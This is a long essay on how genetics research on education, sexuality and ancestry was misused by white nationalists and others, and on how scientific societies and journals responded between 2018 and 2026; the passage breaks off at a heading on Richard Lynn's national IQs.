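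The samples had been far too small. In a GWAS, the test statistic for a variant is roughly the sample size times the share of the trait's variance that the variant explains, and it must reach about 30 to pass the usual threshold. The strongest variants for education each explained about 0.02 per cent of the variance, so a study needs about 30 / 0.0002 = 150,000 people to have an even chance of detecting such a variant.

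No team could recruit enough people for a study of behaviour, but medical researchers had already collected DNA from large numbers of people and had usually asked them how long they stayed at school. In 2011 the economists Daniel Benjamin, David Cesarini and Philipp Koellinger founded the Social Science Genetic Association Consortium to pool these data. Each of its four studies of educational attainment, meaning years of schooling completed, was much larger than the one before.

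| Year | People studied | Variants found | Variance in schooling that the score predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 126,559 | 3 | about 2% |
| 2016 | 293,723 | 74 | about 3% |
| 2018 | 1.1 million | 1,271 | 11 to 13% |
| 2022 | 3.0 million | 3,952 | 12 to 16% |

The last column reflects more than biology. When the consortium compared siblings in 2018, the effects of the variants were about 40 per cent smaller than in the main analysis. Much of what the score picks up is therefore family background, ancestry or the tendency of educated people to marry each other. Tripling the sample after 2018 improved prediction very little.

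### How an FAQ document works

The founders expected people to misread this work, and from 2013 they published an FAQ with each study. The 2018 FAQ was 27 pages long. The researchers rephrased the conclusions they feared readers would draw as questions, and usually answered "no" with a reason.

The study's published explanation first addressed whether researchers had found "the gene" for education. They had not, because the effects were tiny. Each copy of a typical variant was associated with less than two extra weeks of schooling.

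Another question was whether genes fix a person's education at conception. The authors answered that genes would not do so even if they accounted for all the differences in education between people. If the variants help pupils to memorise, for example, they would matter in schools that test memory, but might stop mattering if the schools changed their exams. The authors also borrowed the economist Arthur Goldberger's example that glasses would be just as useful even if all differences in eyesight were genetic.

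They also denied that the score could predict how far a particular person would go in school. If, for illustration, years of schooling have a standard deviation of 3, guessing the average for everyone will typically be off by about 3 years. A score that explains 12 per cent of the variance reduces the typical error only to 3 × √0.88, or about 2.8 years.

On race, they explained that comparing the scores of different ancestry groups is meaningless. The score predicted only 1.6 per cent of the variance among African Americans, which supported their caution about other populations. They thought any practical policy response to the study would be premature. They accepted that people might misuse the results, but did not think this was a good enough reason to avoid producing potentially useful knowledge.

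This explanation is hard to fault, because it gives reasons as well as warnings and is much more specific than scientific societies' earlier statements about race and IQ. Other teams copied the format, and Cho and Lee list a public repository of such documents. Straub and colleagues welcome them but think that building lasting trust will take more. However, the consortium could not control which of its numbers people remembered. In one American sample, 57 per cent of people in the top fifth of scores had finished college, against 12 per cent in the bottom fifth. A gap that large makes the score seem useful for individuals, even though it could still be nearly useless for them. Researchers only later ran experiments on whether explanatory texts change what readers believe.

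The 2018 document did not stop people from misusing the study. On 15 September, some weeks after the study came out, an anonymous user of the message board 4chan claimed that its data contained proof of racial differences and asked others to "run the numbers". According to Scientific American, within two hours somebody had looked up the variants in a public catalogue of genomes from 26 populations and posted a table of 15 that supposedly raise intelligence and are more common in Europeans than in Africans. Five days later the table had more than 200 variants.

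The table listed only variants that fitted the claim. If all 1,271 variants in the study had differed between the two populations by chance, about half of them, or more than 600, would have been more common in Europeans. A list of 200 therefore shows nothing without a count of the variants that go the other way. Users reposted the table more than 500 times over the next four years, and the Buffalo gunman copied a version into his manifesto. Benjamin learned that the table existed only after the shooting. His team had prepared an answer to the argument, but nobody was watching for when it would be needed.

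### The 2019 study of same-sex behaviour

The most elaborate attempt to prepare the public for a result came a year later. In August 2019 Andrea Ganna, Brendan Zietsch and colleagues published in *Science* a GWAS of 477,522 people in Britain and the United States who had said whether they had ever had sex with someone of the same sex. Five variants passed the threshold for genome-wide significance. The researchers estimated that all common variants together accounted for 8 to 25 per cent of the variation in the answers. But their estimates of each variant's effect were so imprecise that a score built from them predicted less than 1 per cent of that variation.

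Before publication, the team discussed the results with LGBTQ advocacy groups, and the British charity Sense about Science helped with workshops on how to explain them. The researchers then launched a website for the public, where they stressed that there is no "gay gene" and that nobody could use the findings to predict a person's sexuality. Many newspapers put the point about the "gay gene" in their headlines.

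Several members of the team worked at the Broad Institute, where some of their colleagues thought they should not have published the study. Steven Reilly, a geneticist who helped to run the institute's LGBTQ staff group, told *The New York Times* that he deeply disagreed with the decision. Joseph Vitti, another geneticist there, wrote that he had yet to see a convincing argument that the benefits outweighed the possible harms. The institute was unusually open about the disagreement and published critical essays by its own staff on its website beside its account of the study. Members of the team replied that the data were already available to other researchers, who might analyse them less carefully.

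Critics also attacked the question, because it grouped someone who had experimented once with someone who had only ever had partners of the same sex. The consultations came after the team had chosen what to study, so they could do little about this and mostly affected how the team described the results.

By October an American entrepreneur, Joel Bellenson, was selling an app called "How Gay Are You?" for $5.50 through GenePlaza, an online shop where people upload their DNA data. It used the study's variants to place customers on a scale of attraction to their own sex, which the researchers had specifically said was impossible. Suppose 4 in 100 people report a same-sex partner and a score explains 1 per cent of the underlying variation. Among the tenth of people with the highest scores, about 6 in 100 would report one, so a "high" result would mislead at least nine out of ten customers who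 received it. Bellenson lived in Uganda, where gay sex was a crime, and critics feared what a family or an official there might do with such a result.

Ganna complained to GenePlaza, Vitti started a petition, and the shop removed the app that autumn. No one seems to have documented harm to any customer. The researchers' website had not deterred Bellenson, but a direct complaint to the company distributing his app got it removed. That remedy depends on a company that cares about its reputation, and there was no such company to complain to about 4chan.

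### Who shares genetics papers

Until 2020 geneticists knew about such cases mainly from anecdotes. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Why white supremacists are chugging milk (and why geneticists are alarmed)* describes one that John Novembre had begun to present at the end of his talks. In 2017 a group of white nationalists drank milk in public to celebrate the ability to digest it as adults. A related social media post included a map from a scientific paper on the trait.

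Carlson and Harris (2020), in *Quantifying and contextualizing the impact of bioRxiv preprints*, measured how common this kind of interest was. They collected 331,696 Twitter posts about 1,800 widely read biology preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review. Few users describe their politics in their profiles, so Carlson and Harris studied the users' followers, on the principle that people tend to connect with others like themselves. They used a statistical model to group words that often occur together in the followers' profiles. For example, a user whose followers often write "PhD" and "professor" is probably an academic.

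As a check, they chose 20 prominent white nationalist accounts and calculated what share of each user's followers also followed each of the 20. They then took the median of the 20 figures for each user. This was 0.1 per cent for a typical user and below 1 per cent for 95 per cent of users. They counted anyone above 2 per cent as connected to the white nationalist network.

| Share of a preprint's Twitter audience connected to the network | Number of preprints |
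|---|---|
| Under 1% | 1,286 |
| 1 to 5% | 332 |
| Over 5% | 182 |
| Over 30% (included in the row above) | 14 |

For about one preprint in ten, this group made up more than 5 per cent of the audience, and in extreme cases more than half. These preprints were concentrated in fields such as genetics, neuroscience and animal behaviour. Scientists cited them no more often than other preprints, but news organisations mentioned them more often. Academics still made up most of the audience for 96 per cent of all the preprints.

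The method shows who follows a user but not what the user thinks. An anti-racist researcher who monitors the far right might attract some of the same followers, and Carlson and Harris say they are not accusing any individual. They also chose only popular preprints. Even so, the audience was large enough that anyone who posts a paper on the genetics of behaviour should expect it.

### Readers who know some genetics

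Many explanations of science assume that people misuse it because they don't understand it. The sociologist Aaron Panofsky and his colleagues tested that assumption by reading what white nationalists write to each other. For *Genetic ancestry testing among white nationalists* (2019), he and Joan Donovan closely analysed 153 posts in which members of Stormfront, a long-running white nationalist forum, shared their DNA ancestry results. *Ancestry inferences from DNA testing results* reports that the tests confirmed the identity 53 members had hoped for, while 49 received results that upset or confused them.

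The forum rarely expelled members whose DNA tests showed non-European ancestry. Other members helped them explain the result away, sometimes by claiming that Jews controlled the testing companies, but more often with scientific arguments. Akpan (2017) reports in *How white supremacists respond when their DNA says they're not 'white'* that 1,260 of the 2,341 replies offered an educational or scientific explanation. Some dismissed a few per cent of non-European ancestry as statistical error, which is possible for a result that small.

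Panofsky, Dasgupta and Iturriaga (2021), in *How White nationalists mobilize genetics*, quote a woman who was alarmed because a company had assigned her adopted sister to L3, an African maternal lineage. Another member replied that all the maternal lineages found outside Africa descend from L3, and that the DNA involved is a tiny part of the genome and does not affect skin colour or bone structure. Both statements are correct, and he was using them to reassure her that she could still count her sister as white.

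Others in the same movement collect research. One website lists over 900 papers and essays, including articles from *Science* and classics of race science. It uses the name "human biodiversity", a phrase taken from an anthropologist who rejected racial categories. The site's users turn this material into images and links for online arguments. Diagrams of genetic ancestry are especially popular, according to *Typological thinking in human genomics research*, because they still look technical after people remove the captions and relabel the clusters as races.

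A smaller group does its own studies. Emil Kirkegaard, who wrote that hunter-gatherers were "duller" than farmers, helped found the OpenPsych journals for research that ordinary journals kept rejecting. The journals are free and publish their reviews openly, so their editors can claim to follow scientific ideals better than their critics do. The network has also brought younger contributors to *Mankind Quarterly*. In 2019 Kirkegaard and three co-authors published a paper in a journal of the American Psychological Association, claiming that polygenic scores explain why Jewish participants in a Wisconsin study had higher IQs than Christians. But the scores mostly reflected ancestry. Sociologists who work with genetic data replied that if the difference in scores meant what the paper claimed, the Jewish group should have been four standard deviations, or 60 IQ points, ahead, when it was only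 slightly above average.

Panofsky and colleagues conclude that nobody can dismiss such people as ignorant. That is true of the forum member who explained L3, but the 4chan table and the Wisconsin paper contained basic errors. These favoured the conclusion the writers wanted, and people who could explain maternal lineages did not look for the errors. The milk drinkers were right that most northern Europeans can digest milk, but they left out that about 90 per cent of Tutsi in East Africa can too, thanks to variants that arose separately, as Richardson notes in her discussion of Lahn.

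An explanation can therefore correct a mistake without changing the purpose behind it. There is evidence that experts can slow the spread of science denial by answering it, but Carlson and Harris doubt that this will work on people who accept the science and use it for racist ends. Replying also has a drawback, because those behind the Wisconsin paper could then say that leading researchers were debating them.

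FAQ documents are still useful, because journalists, teachers and others who meet the 4chan table without knowing what to think of it far outnumber committed white nationalists, and they need the counterargument. But the documents sit on the researchers' websites, while the table circulates as a single image with no link to them. *Confronting the "Weaponization" of Genetics by Racists Online and Elsewhere* (Panofsky, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024) recommends that geneticists communicate where the misuse happens and change the routine research practices that make their work so easy to adapt. The second recommendation is harder to follow. Benjamin's team still sorted participants into continental groups in its 2022 study of three million people, although he thought the science probably did not require it. He told Scientific American that "researchers want labels" and that the alternatives were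 still in development.

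## What the professional societies said and did, 2018 to 2026

Until 2018 the American Society of Human Genetics (ASHG) seldom spoke publicly about racist uses of genetics. In a 2023 statement on the society's history, its board described the few comments it did make as too often "halting, brief, reactive or equivocal". In October 2018, when newspapers reported on the milk-drinking white nationalists, ASHG published a short statement in its journal denouncing attempts to link genetics with racial supremacy. Its president, David Nelson, said the society was responding to "a resurgence of bogus claims". ASHG stated that genetics cannot support a claim that one group is superior to another, and that "race itself is a social construct".

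By rejecting the idea of superiority, ASHG avoided the mistake of UNESCO's first committee, which had claimed more than anyone knew about people's abilities. But hereditarians usually deny that they are ranking anyone. They claim only to report an average difference in test scores between groups and its likely cause, and rejecting superiority doesn't answer that claim. The better reply, though it takes longer to explain, is that neither heritability within groups nor polygenic scores can show what causes a difference between them.

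Two years later President Donald Trump made the claim at a rally in Minnesota. On 18 September 2020 he told a mostly white crowd that they had good genes and mentioned "the racehorse theory", the belief that people, like racehorses, owe their quality to breeding. Six days later ASHG issued its *Statement Regarding Concepts of "Good Genes"* (2020). The society said there was no factual basis for defining "communities or regions of people with 'good' or 'bad' genes". It added that education, environment, wealth and health care often matter more than genes, and that false genetic theories had led to forced sterilisation and the Holocaust.

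ASHG referred only to "recent comments about the role of genetics in society" and did not mention Trump or Minnesota. It may have been vague because the election was six weeks away and American charities are not allowed to take sides between candidates. But someone who had missed the rally would not have known whom ASHG was correcting.

### What the Buffalo gunman cited

On 14 May 2022 an 18-year-old white supremacist murdered ten Black people at a supermarket in Buffalo, New York. He had posted a 180-page document online, and in five pages of it he cited 25 peer-reviewed studies as evidence that white people are superior. About half of the studies used racial labels, and all but seven sorted people by continental ancestry, according to the magazine Undark's analysis in *A Field at a Crossroads*.

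Some of the studies were race science, including work by Rushton, and others were ordinary genetics that somebody had distorted. The gunman cited a 1998 study as proof that a variant linked to high IQ is especially common in Europeans. Mark Thomas, a geneticist at University College London, pointed out that researchers had thought the variant was linked to *low* IQ.

The gunman had probably read few of these papers. The sociologist Aaron Panofsky thinks he copied ready-made images from blogs, Reddit and 4chan. One was the table of education variants from the 2018 study. Carlson found versions of it in more than 5,100 posts on 4chan. Someone who came across the research in this form could not have seen the cautions in the original papers.

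Another image shows that small alterations can reverse a scientific figure's message. In 2010 Jinchuan Xing and colleagues published a plot of human genetic diversity in the journal *Genomics*. Each dot was a person, and people with similar DNA appeared close together. An unknown person added the title "The Genetic Reality of Race" in bold red letters, put the paper's own title underneath in much smaller type, and labelled the American dots "Pre-European Diaspora" so that nobody would mistake them for white Americans. The gunman allegedly used this version as the banner of the account on which he broadcast the killings. Carlson found it in more than a thousand 4chan posts over eight years.

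Clusters on such a plot depend partly on whom the researchers sampled. Suppose 20 villages lie along a road, and the people in each differ slightly in their genes from those in the next. A researcher who samples 300 people, 100 each from the first, tenth and last villages, will see three separate clusters. Another who also samples 300 people, but takes 15 from every village, will see a continuous band.

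In "Toward a More Uniform Sampling of Human Genetic Diversity", Xing's team had set out to fill gaps of this kind. When they added people from regions that earlier studies had neglected, their estimate of the share of genetic variation that lies between populations fell from about 16 per cent to about 11. The person who retitled the figure had used it to argue the opposite of what they found.

### The first responses

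Five days after the murders, the Institute for Behavioral Genetics at the University of Colorado published its *IBG Statement in Response to the Buffalo Shooting* (2022). The institute's members condemned the misuse of their research and listed their own responsibilities, which included knowing the field's history.

ASHG (2022) followed on 27 May with its angriest statement so far. Its president, Charles Rotimi, condemned attempts to justify "white supremacy's evil core" with genetics and described human variation as a strength of a single humanity. He also committed the society to "advancing equity, diversity and inclusion". He said geneticists had a duty to condemn falsehoods and champion facts, but did not suggest they change how they do research.

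Robbee Wedow, a co-author of the education study, did suggest that. With Daphne Martschenko and Sam Trejo, he argued in *Scientists Must Consider the Risk of Racist Misappropriation of Research* that nobody had the job of weighing such risks. In the United States, the boards that approve research on people can consider harm to the participants but not wider effects on society. Many genetic studies do not go before a board because they use data without names attached. The three wanted funders to ask applicants for a plan to reduce social risks. They did not want anyone to censor research and accepted that scientists cannot foresee every misuse.

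They also explained how arbitrary the gunman's table was. If the original study had used a million people of African ancestry, someone could have picked variants from its results to "prove" that Black people have the genetic advantage.

David Hugh-Jones, a social scientist, thought the reaction would backfire. In *On Nazis who read genetics*, a blog post from the same month, he wrote that he suspected geneticists who call comparisons between ancestral groups impossible mean "scientifically difficult, and politically impossible". He considered the claim of impossibility disingenuous. He argued that scientists lose public trust if they subordinate their work to politics, and that extremists gain from it.

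Hugh-Jones was right to worry about overstatement. Wedow and his co-authors had written that there is "absolutely no evidence" of genetic differences in cognitive performance between groups. That claim is open to the objection Earl Green raised in 1975, that there is no good evidence either way. But Hugh-Jones underrated the scientific difficulty, because even with more money and political freedom, researchers still couldn't control people's environments.

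Carlson complained that many scientists treated a stern repudiation as enough. He wanted them to find out who was using research in each field, and to work with teachers, unions and community groups as the anthropologist Franz Boas had in 1939. Boas had answered a report by Laughlin with rallies, radio programmes and an audit of what school textbooks taught about race.

### Changing samples, figures and labels

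The most concrete proposals came that October in *Counter the weaponization of genetics research by extremists*, published in *Nature* (Carlson, Henn and colleagues, 2022). Sohini Ramachandran, a population geneticist, wrote it with three colleagues after finding a figure from one of her papers in the gunman's document.

They asked geneticists to study many more people from Africa, according to a summary in UC Davis Genome Center's *Recent Publication*. Africa has more genetic diversity than any other continent, and sampling only a few African populations understates it. On a plot, a few hundred people from one or two places can form a neat "African" cluster.

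Carlson and colleagues also asked researchers to reconsider the standard figures, because readers easily mistake them for pictures of separate races. Martschenko later supported designing figures that are harder to turn into memes.

Labels have a similar effect. In April 2022, a month before the shooting, the bioethicist Anna Lewis and 19 others argued in *Science* against sorting people by continent. They warned that race would return "through the back door", because readers translate continents into races. Lewis thinks many studies need no groups, since researchers can calculate how genetically similar any two people are, as Ding and colleagues did. Benjamin's team made a smaller change, replacing "European ancestry" with "European genetic ancestries". The new term is more precise, but few people outside genetics are likely to notice the difference.

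Better sampling is worth having even if it deters nobody from misusing the research, because it makes the science more accurate and helps patients whom researchers have neglected. New figures and labels would probably do less against misuse. Anyone with modest skills can draw the old kind of plot from public data, the person who made the education table needed no figure, and the old images still circulate. But by switching to new figures, geneticists could avoid adding more images of the old kind.

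### ASHG investigates itself

Meanwhile, ASHG's board had approved an inquiry into the society's past in 2020, during the protests over racial injustice. The board asked for telling examples rather than a complete history. The investigators searched hundreds of articles, interviews and speeches, mostly American and from 1948 onwards. A panel of 13, including geneticists and historians, met four times to review the results, and other members of the society discussed early findings at an open session.

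ASHG published the report in January 2023. It covered the eugenicists among the society's early presidents, the society's silence on race and IQ, and more recent disputes. In one of these, researchers at Arizona State University had used blood samples from the Havasupai tribe for studies its members had not agreed to. The board apologised for the leaders who had promoted eugenics and for the society's silence, which the board said "was a choice".

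The board also promised to publish the report on its website and in its journal, teach the report's lessons at meetings and in training, and recruit more diverse leaders and researchers. It immediately suspended the use of people's names for its awards, and said it would announce further measures in a strategic plan for 2024 to 2028.

ASHG kept the promises that were easiest to check. Its journal published the report in 2023, and in May 2026 ASHG still stated on its history page that it had examined and apologised for past harms. The promises about training and recruitment are harder to judge because the board set no numerical targets.

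Resta and Paul welcomed the inquiry but found serious faults in its account of history. They disputed that the Nazi crimes ended support for eugenics, and they objected that the report presented Muller simply as a critic of eugenics. The report quoted his 1932 speech to the eugenics congress, but not the part where he called it "unquestionable" that "imbeciles should be sterilized".

They were also puzzled that ASHG's report on the political misuse of genetics listed abortion among the methods eugenicists promoted. Leading American eugenicists rarely mentioned abortion, and usually condemned it when they did. In 1926 the American Eugenics Society called it murder, except to save the mother's life. ASHG had therefore lent its authority to a political misuse of history. Opponents of abortion often claim that eugenicists promoted it, and Justice Clarence Thomas relied on that claim in a 2019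 Supreme Court opinion.

Resta and Paul ended by asking why the apology took so long. Historians had been documenting ASHG's links with eugenics in published books for more than 30 years. ASHG gave no explanation in its report. The timing suggests that the protests of 2020 influenced the board more than any new evidence did.

### Britain and Europe, and the behaviour geneticists

In October 2024 *The Guardian* reported that race-science activists had been trying to obtain genetic data from research collections. The British Society for Genetic Medicine and the European Society of Human Genetics replied on 25 October with a statement describing race as a social construct "with no biological or genetic basis" (BSGM, 2024). The societies feared that people from groups already missing from genetic research would become even less willing to donate their DNA.

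That description of race goes further than ASHG's 2018 description, and it invites the familiar reply that ancestry tests prove geneticists wrong. The societies could instead have said that racial categories describe human genetic variation poorly.

The societies' request was better than their definition. They asked the organisations that hold genetic data to run robust and transparent access procedures, and to explain how they decide whether a proposed study is in the public interest. Most earlier statements had not asked anyone in particular to act, but this request went to organisations that could refuse an application.

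In June 2025 the Behavior Genetics Association issued a *Statement Against the Misuse of Behavioral Genetics Research*. Thirty years earlier, after Glayde Whitney's address, the association had said only that he did not speak for it.

| Statement | Occasion | What it said about groups |
|---|---|---|
| ASHG, 2018 | Renewed white supremacist claims | Genetics cannot make one group superior, and race is a social construct |
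| ASHG, 2020 | Trump's remark about "good genes" | Humans do not divide into biologically distinct races |
| ASHG, 2022 | The Buffalo murders | Humanity is one species, and its variation is a strength |
| British and European societies, 2024 | Attempts to obtain genetic data | Race has no biological or genetic basis |

### A government that talks about genes

While discussing immigrants and murder in October 2024, Trump again brought up genes, telling a radio host that "we got a lot of bad genes in our country right now". The Hastings Center published Martschenko's reply, in which she traced similar remarks back to 1988. Trump also regularly calls his opponents "low IQ".

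Back in office, Trump told astronauts in August 2026 that his uncle had loved space and that this was something "we have genetically", according to Raw Story's *Trump tells NASA 'space' is what 'we have genetically'* (2026). Davenport had explained naval officers' love of the sea in much the same way. In November, Trump praised the "GREAT" genetics of his golf club's professional, whose daughter had just won a volleyball award, according to Raw Story's *Trump gushes over his own golf pro's 'GREAT' genetics* (2026). Both remarks are harmless by themselves, but they express the same belief as his remark about immigrants, that genes fix what people are like.

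The government's most direct challenge to geneticists' account of race came in the White House's executive order *Restoring Truth and Sanity to American History* (2025), which Trump signed on 27 March. He accused the Smithsonian Institution, which runs the national museums, of falling under a "divisive, race-centered ideology". For example, he faulted an exhibition of American sculpture for promoting the view that race is "not a biological reality but a social construct". He told the vice president to seek to remove "improper ideology" from the museums, and told officials to work with Congress to stop funding exhibitions that "divide Americans based on race".

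The order applied to museums and did not tell geneticists what to conclude, so it was much milder than the Soviet decree in Lysenko's favour. But a government was again using its control of funding to discourage a view most scientists in the field hold.

ASHG had published the same view in 2018, seven years earlier. A historian of race science pointed this out in an article that ran on Genetic Literacy Project as *Human differences* (2025) and on Live Science as *Scientific consensus shows race is a human invention, not biological reality*. He quoted ASHG's sentence calling race a social construct, then told readers that it came from ASHG and not the Smithsonian. Journalists made similar use of a statement by the American Association of Biological Anthropologists in a news report. The biologist Jerry Coyne discussed that report on his blog in *Now it's Trump vs. the Smithsonian about human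 races* (2025).

ASHG itself does not appear to have replied to the museum order, but it did object to other policies. In February 2025 it criticised a plan to cap what the NIH pays universities for research overheads. That August, in *ASHG Responds to Executive Order on Federal Grantmaking*, it opposed giving political appointees a part in reviewing grants, because this would bring politics into decisions about scientific merit. It also published a joint statement with two other genetics organisations explaining that genes contribute significantly to autism. The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., was then blaming environmental toxins for the rise in diagnoses, even though the president he served exaggerated the importance of genes.

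ASHG has obvious expertise in these subjects, and many of its members depend on NIH grants. Those grants are a good reason to defend scientific review, but they also give the society a reason to avoid a separate dispute about race. Nothing ASHG has published shows that the second reason affected its decision.

ASHG's language on diversity did change in emphasis. In 2023 its board promised to keep prioritising "diversity, equity and inclusion", a phrase then common in American institutions, in its policy work. In January 2025 the new administration began ending federal programmes that used the phrase. In its advocacy priorities for that year, ASHG (2025) called for treatments "accessible to all" and stressed the contribution of genetics to American competitiveness. ASHG's *Public Policy Positions*, the page that sets out its 2026 priorities, refers to benefits for "people everywhere". The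 change looks like caution, but ASHG was already using "people everywhere" in 2020, and it did not withdraw the apology.

European geneticists could speak more bluntly, since they depend far less on American money. In June 2026, *Rare disease genomics and justice* (Clarke, Horn and colleagues, 2026) described "increasingly strong echoes of 20th century eugenics" in white supremacy and Christian nationalism in the United States. The paper reported on a workshop that the European society's ethics committee had helped to start. Angus Clarke was about to become the society's president, according to its newsletter (ESHG, 2026). The society's leaders had met ASHG's in Boston the previous October to discuss working together to protect genomic medicine.

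The International Federation of Human Genetics Societies, which links the regional societies, took a more general approach. In August 2026, Newman (2026) argued in *Professional bodies* that societies should coordinate and become a trusted source of evidence for the public and policymakers. He admitted that it is hard to know when to join a debate, especially as many societies rely on volunteers with full-time jobs who cannot keep up with the news. He did not mention race or eugenics, the subjects on which societies have most often had to decide whether to speak.

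### Whether anyone outside changed course

There is little sign that these statements changed what outsiders did. Trump repeated his claims about genes after 2020, although he may never have heard of ASHG's reply. The education table was already circulating when ASHG published its 2018 statement, and people kept posting it for years.

ASHG published the first of these statements in a journal that hardly anyone but geneticists reads, and the clearest response came from other geneticists. In its *IBG Acknowledgement Behavior Genetics History* (2023), the Colorado institute wrote that it "wholeheartedly" agreed with ASHG. This supports the objection that societies issue statements mainly to reassure their own members. According to Serpico, members of the committee behind the 1970s resolution came to think that a scientific society could not write a politically effective statement at all.

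But reassuring members has some value. The Colorado institute went on to explain the limits of heritability, which its new students should learn early. Publishing a position also makes it harder for a society to drift towards the opposite one, which matters in a field whose leaders were once eugenicists.

Some critics want the societies to speak out more forcefully. *Scientists must push back against Trump's genetic exclusion campaigns*, in Times Higher Education, urges geneticists to repeat their message widely and often, and questions whether research can ever be free of politics. Early-career researchers asked for "a more proactive, united response", according to the University of Oxford's *Early Career Researchers Propose Ethical Best Practices*. They worried about both racist uses of the research and companies that offer to select embryos for IQ.

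Just repeating a message may not help much if nobody who receives it has a reason to act on it. The app that claimed to measure same-sex attraction disappeared after Ganna and others complained directly to the shop that sold it. In 2020 ASHG could have written to the Trump campaign, or explained to reporters still covering the rally what was wrong with the racehorse theory. Either might have failed, but ASHG would have been addressing people who could correct the claim or report the correction.

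The historian's 2025 article is the best evidence that a society's statement was useful outside genetics. Because ASHG had put its view on record, he could show readers in one sentence that the White House was disputing the geneticists as well as a museum. But the statement took seven years to become useful in this way, and it helped someone who already agreed with it.

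## Journals' rules on harmful findings, 2020 to 2026

A journal editor can decide whether to publish a study, while a professional society can only give its opinion of it. Before publication, the editor can refuse a paper or ask for changes, such as an explanation of how readers might misunderstand the result. After publication, the editor can attach a warning called an expression of concern, print a correction, or retract the paper. A retracted paper usually stays online with a notice that its results are unreliable.

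Editors traditionally retracted papers for fraud or serious error. Around 2020, some authors and editors began to give harm or misuse as a reason too. In July 2020, a team of psychologists asked to withdraw a 2019 paper because of its "continued misuse" in the media, according to Retraction Watch's *Authors of study on race and police killings ask for its retraction* (2020). They had studied only people whom the police had shot dead, so the paper could show the race of the victims but not how likely a Black or a white person was to be shot. Commentators were using it to make claims about that likelihood. The psychologists soon revised their explanation and blamed their own careless description of the results. That was a better reason, because authors can correct an overstatement but can't control who quotes them.

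In 2021 the journal *Psychological Reports* retracted several papers by J. Philippe Rushton, who had died nine years earlier. Retraction Watch's *Journal retracts more articles for being “unethical, scientifically flawed”* (2021) quotes the editors, who also described the papers as "based on racist ideas and agenda". Scientific flaws alone would have justified the retractions. Because the editors gave several reasons, nobody can tell whether they would have kept a sound paper with an equally unwelcome conclusion.

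### The *Nature Human Behaviour* guidance

Springer Nature, the publisher of *Nature* and its sister journals, wrote much broader rules. *Nature Human Behaviour*, one of those journals, introduced them in August 2022 in an editorial called "Science must respect the dignity and rights of all humans". The full text, *Editorial Principles and Guidance*, lets editors consider harm to people who took no part in the research. If a substantial risk of harm outweighs the benefits, editors can refuse a paper, or amend or retract one they have already published, even if an ethics committee approved the study.

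The rules cover content in four categories:

1. It assumes that one human group is inherently superior to another.
2. It undermines a group's rights and dignity, or "could reasonably be perceived" to do so.
3. It disparages a person or group, directly or indirectly.
4. It presents a "singular, privileged" perspective as if it applied to everyone.

Authors who group people by race, sex, religion or similar categories must also justify the categories, explain how they assigned people to them, and state whether they controlled for factors such as income and nutrition. Few critics objected to these requirements, which would improve most papers on group differences.

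The argument for the guidance is that ethics committees consider only harm to participants, a gap Robbee Wedow and his co-authors also described. The ten people murdered in Buffalo that May had not taken part in the studies the gunman cited, so no committee would have had to consider them. Stavroula Kousta, the journal's chief editor, rejected the view that editors should judge such research on scientific merit alone, according to BioEdge's *Is politics invading a leading science journal?* Scientists already accept a similar limit on research that could help someone spread a disease.

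Critics thought the standards were far too vague. Quillette (2022), an online magazine that often criticises progressive politics, objected to extending protections for research participants to anyone a finding might stigmatise. The phrase "could reasonably be perceived" is especially loose, because two reasonable editors could disagree about the same paper. In *It Is Bad To Alter Or Retract Published Research*, the journalist Jesse Singal (2022) argued that the standards' real purpose was to give editors more grounds for rejecting papers, including papers without factual errors.

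Others expected political bias. The psychologist Steven Pinker, quoted in City Journal's *And Yet It Moves*, called the journal "an enforcer of a political creed". His complaint is also about trust, because if editors would print evidence against a genetic difference between groups but suppress evidence for one, readers would learn nothing from seeing only evidence against it. Even geneticists who were right would then find it harder to persuade doubters.

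In an experiment with about 4,000 Americans, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2023, the economist Floyd Zhang told some participants that *Nature* had endorsed Joe Biden for president in 2020. Trump supporters who learned this trusted *Nature* much less and were less willing to read its advice on Covid-19. Endorsing a candidate is more openly political than setting a rule about harm, so the guidance may have reduced trust in the journals less than the endorsement did.

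The journal stressed to its critics that the guidelines were not mandatory, according to The College Fix's *Publication emphasizes guidelines are not mandatory*. But the publisher's text does "require" respect for the dignity of human groups, and it lets editors decide when to refuse a paper. This discretion may reduce the number of refusals, but it makes each one harder to predict. The critics were right about the wording, though this doesn't refute the argument that somebody should consider the people a study describes.

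Journals keep their refusals confidential, so outsiders cannot count how often editors have rejected papers under the guidance. They also cannot count the papers that researchers never submitted because of it. *Nature* published a result about genes and cognitive scores in 2026, so the publisher has not banned the subject.

A case at a smaller journal, unconnected to Springer Nature, came closer to what the critics had feared. In June 2026 the journal of New Zealand's College of Clinical Psychologists retracted an article by Arna Mitchell, who had questioned claims that psychology is a tool of "white power". The College Fix's *Journal retracts paper skeptical of ‘white power’ in psychology* (2026) reports that the journal said the article conflicted with its "values". The College Fix is a conservative outlet that campaigns on such cases, but a retraction on those grounds gives readers reason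 to suspect that the editors were protecting a political position from criticism.

### A narrower standard for comparing groups

Two American expert groups proposed more exact rules in 2023. The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which advise the government, published *Using Population Descriptors in Genetics and Genomics Research* at the NIH's request. The report recommended that researchers never use race as a stand-in for genetic variation or as a basis for assigning people to genetic ancestry groups. It warned against treating any human group as uniform, sharply separate or unchanging. For most studies, it preferred measures of genetic similarity. It accepted race mainly in research on health disparities, where racism may be one of the causes.

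The committee also asked researchers to measure environmental factors directly, such as air pollution in a study of asthma, instead of using racial labels as a proxy for them. The Academies can only make recommendations, so the effect depends on whether funders and journals require researchers to follow them.

The Hastings Center, a bioethics institute, published *Wrestling with Social and Behavioral Genomics* (Meyer, Appelbaum and colleagues, 2023). Its 19 authors included some of the field's critics and Daniel Benjamin, who co-founded the consortium behind the education studies. They wrote that researchers who study a "sensitive" trait, such as intelligence, within one group should take extra care over how they work and how they explain the results. They also wrote that, without a compelling justification, nobody should conduct, fund or publish a study that compares such a trait between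 groups defined by race or ethnicity, or by ancestry that readers could easily mistake for race.

They all agreed that the justification must include a convincing argument that the study's design could produce valid results. They disagreed on whether it must also show that the expected benefits to society outweigh the risks.

The disagreement makes no practical difference yet for the most disputed question, whether genes explain gaps in test scores between racial groups. No available design can separate the effects of genes from those of environment across such groups, so a proposed study would fail the condition that all the authors accept. If somebody invented a valid design, one camp would let the study go ahead, and the other would ask what good the answer could do.

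This standard is easier to apply than the *Nature Human Behaviour* guidance because it covers one kind of study, and authors can tell in advance whether it covers theirs. Its first requirement is scientific, and a hereditarian can try to meet it.

### Richard Lynn's national IQs

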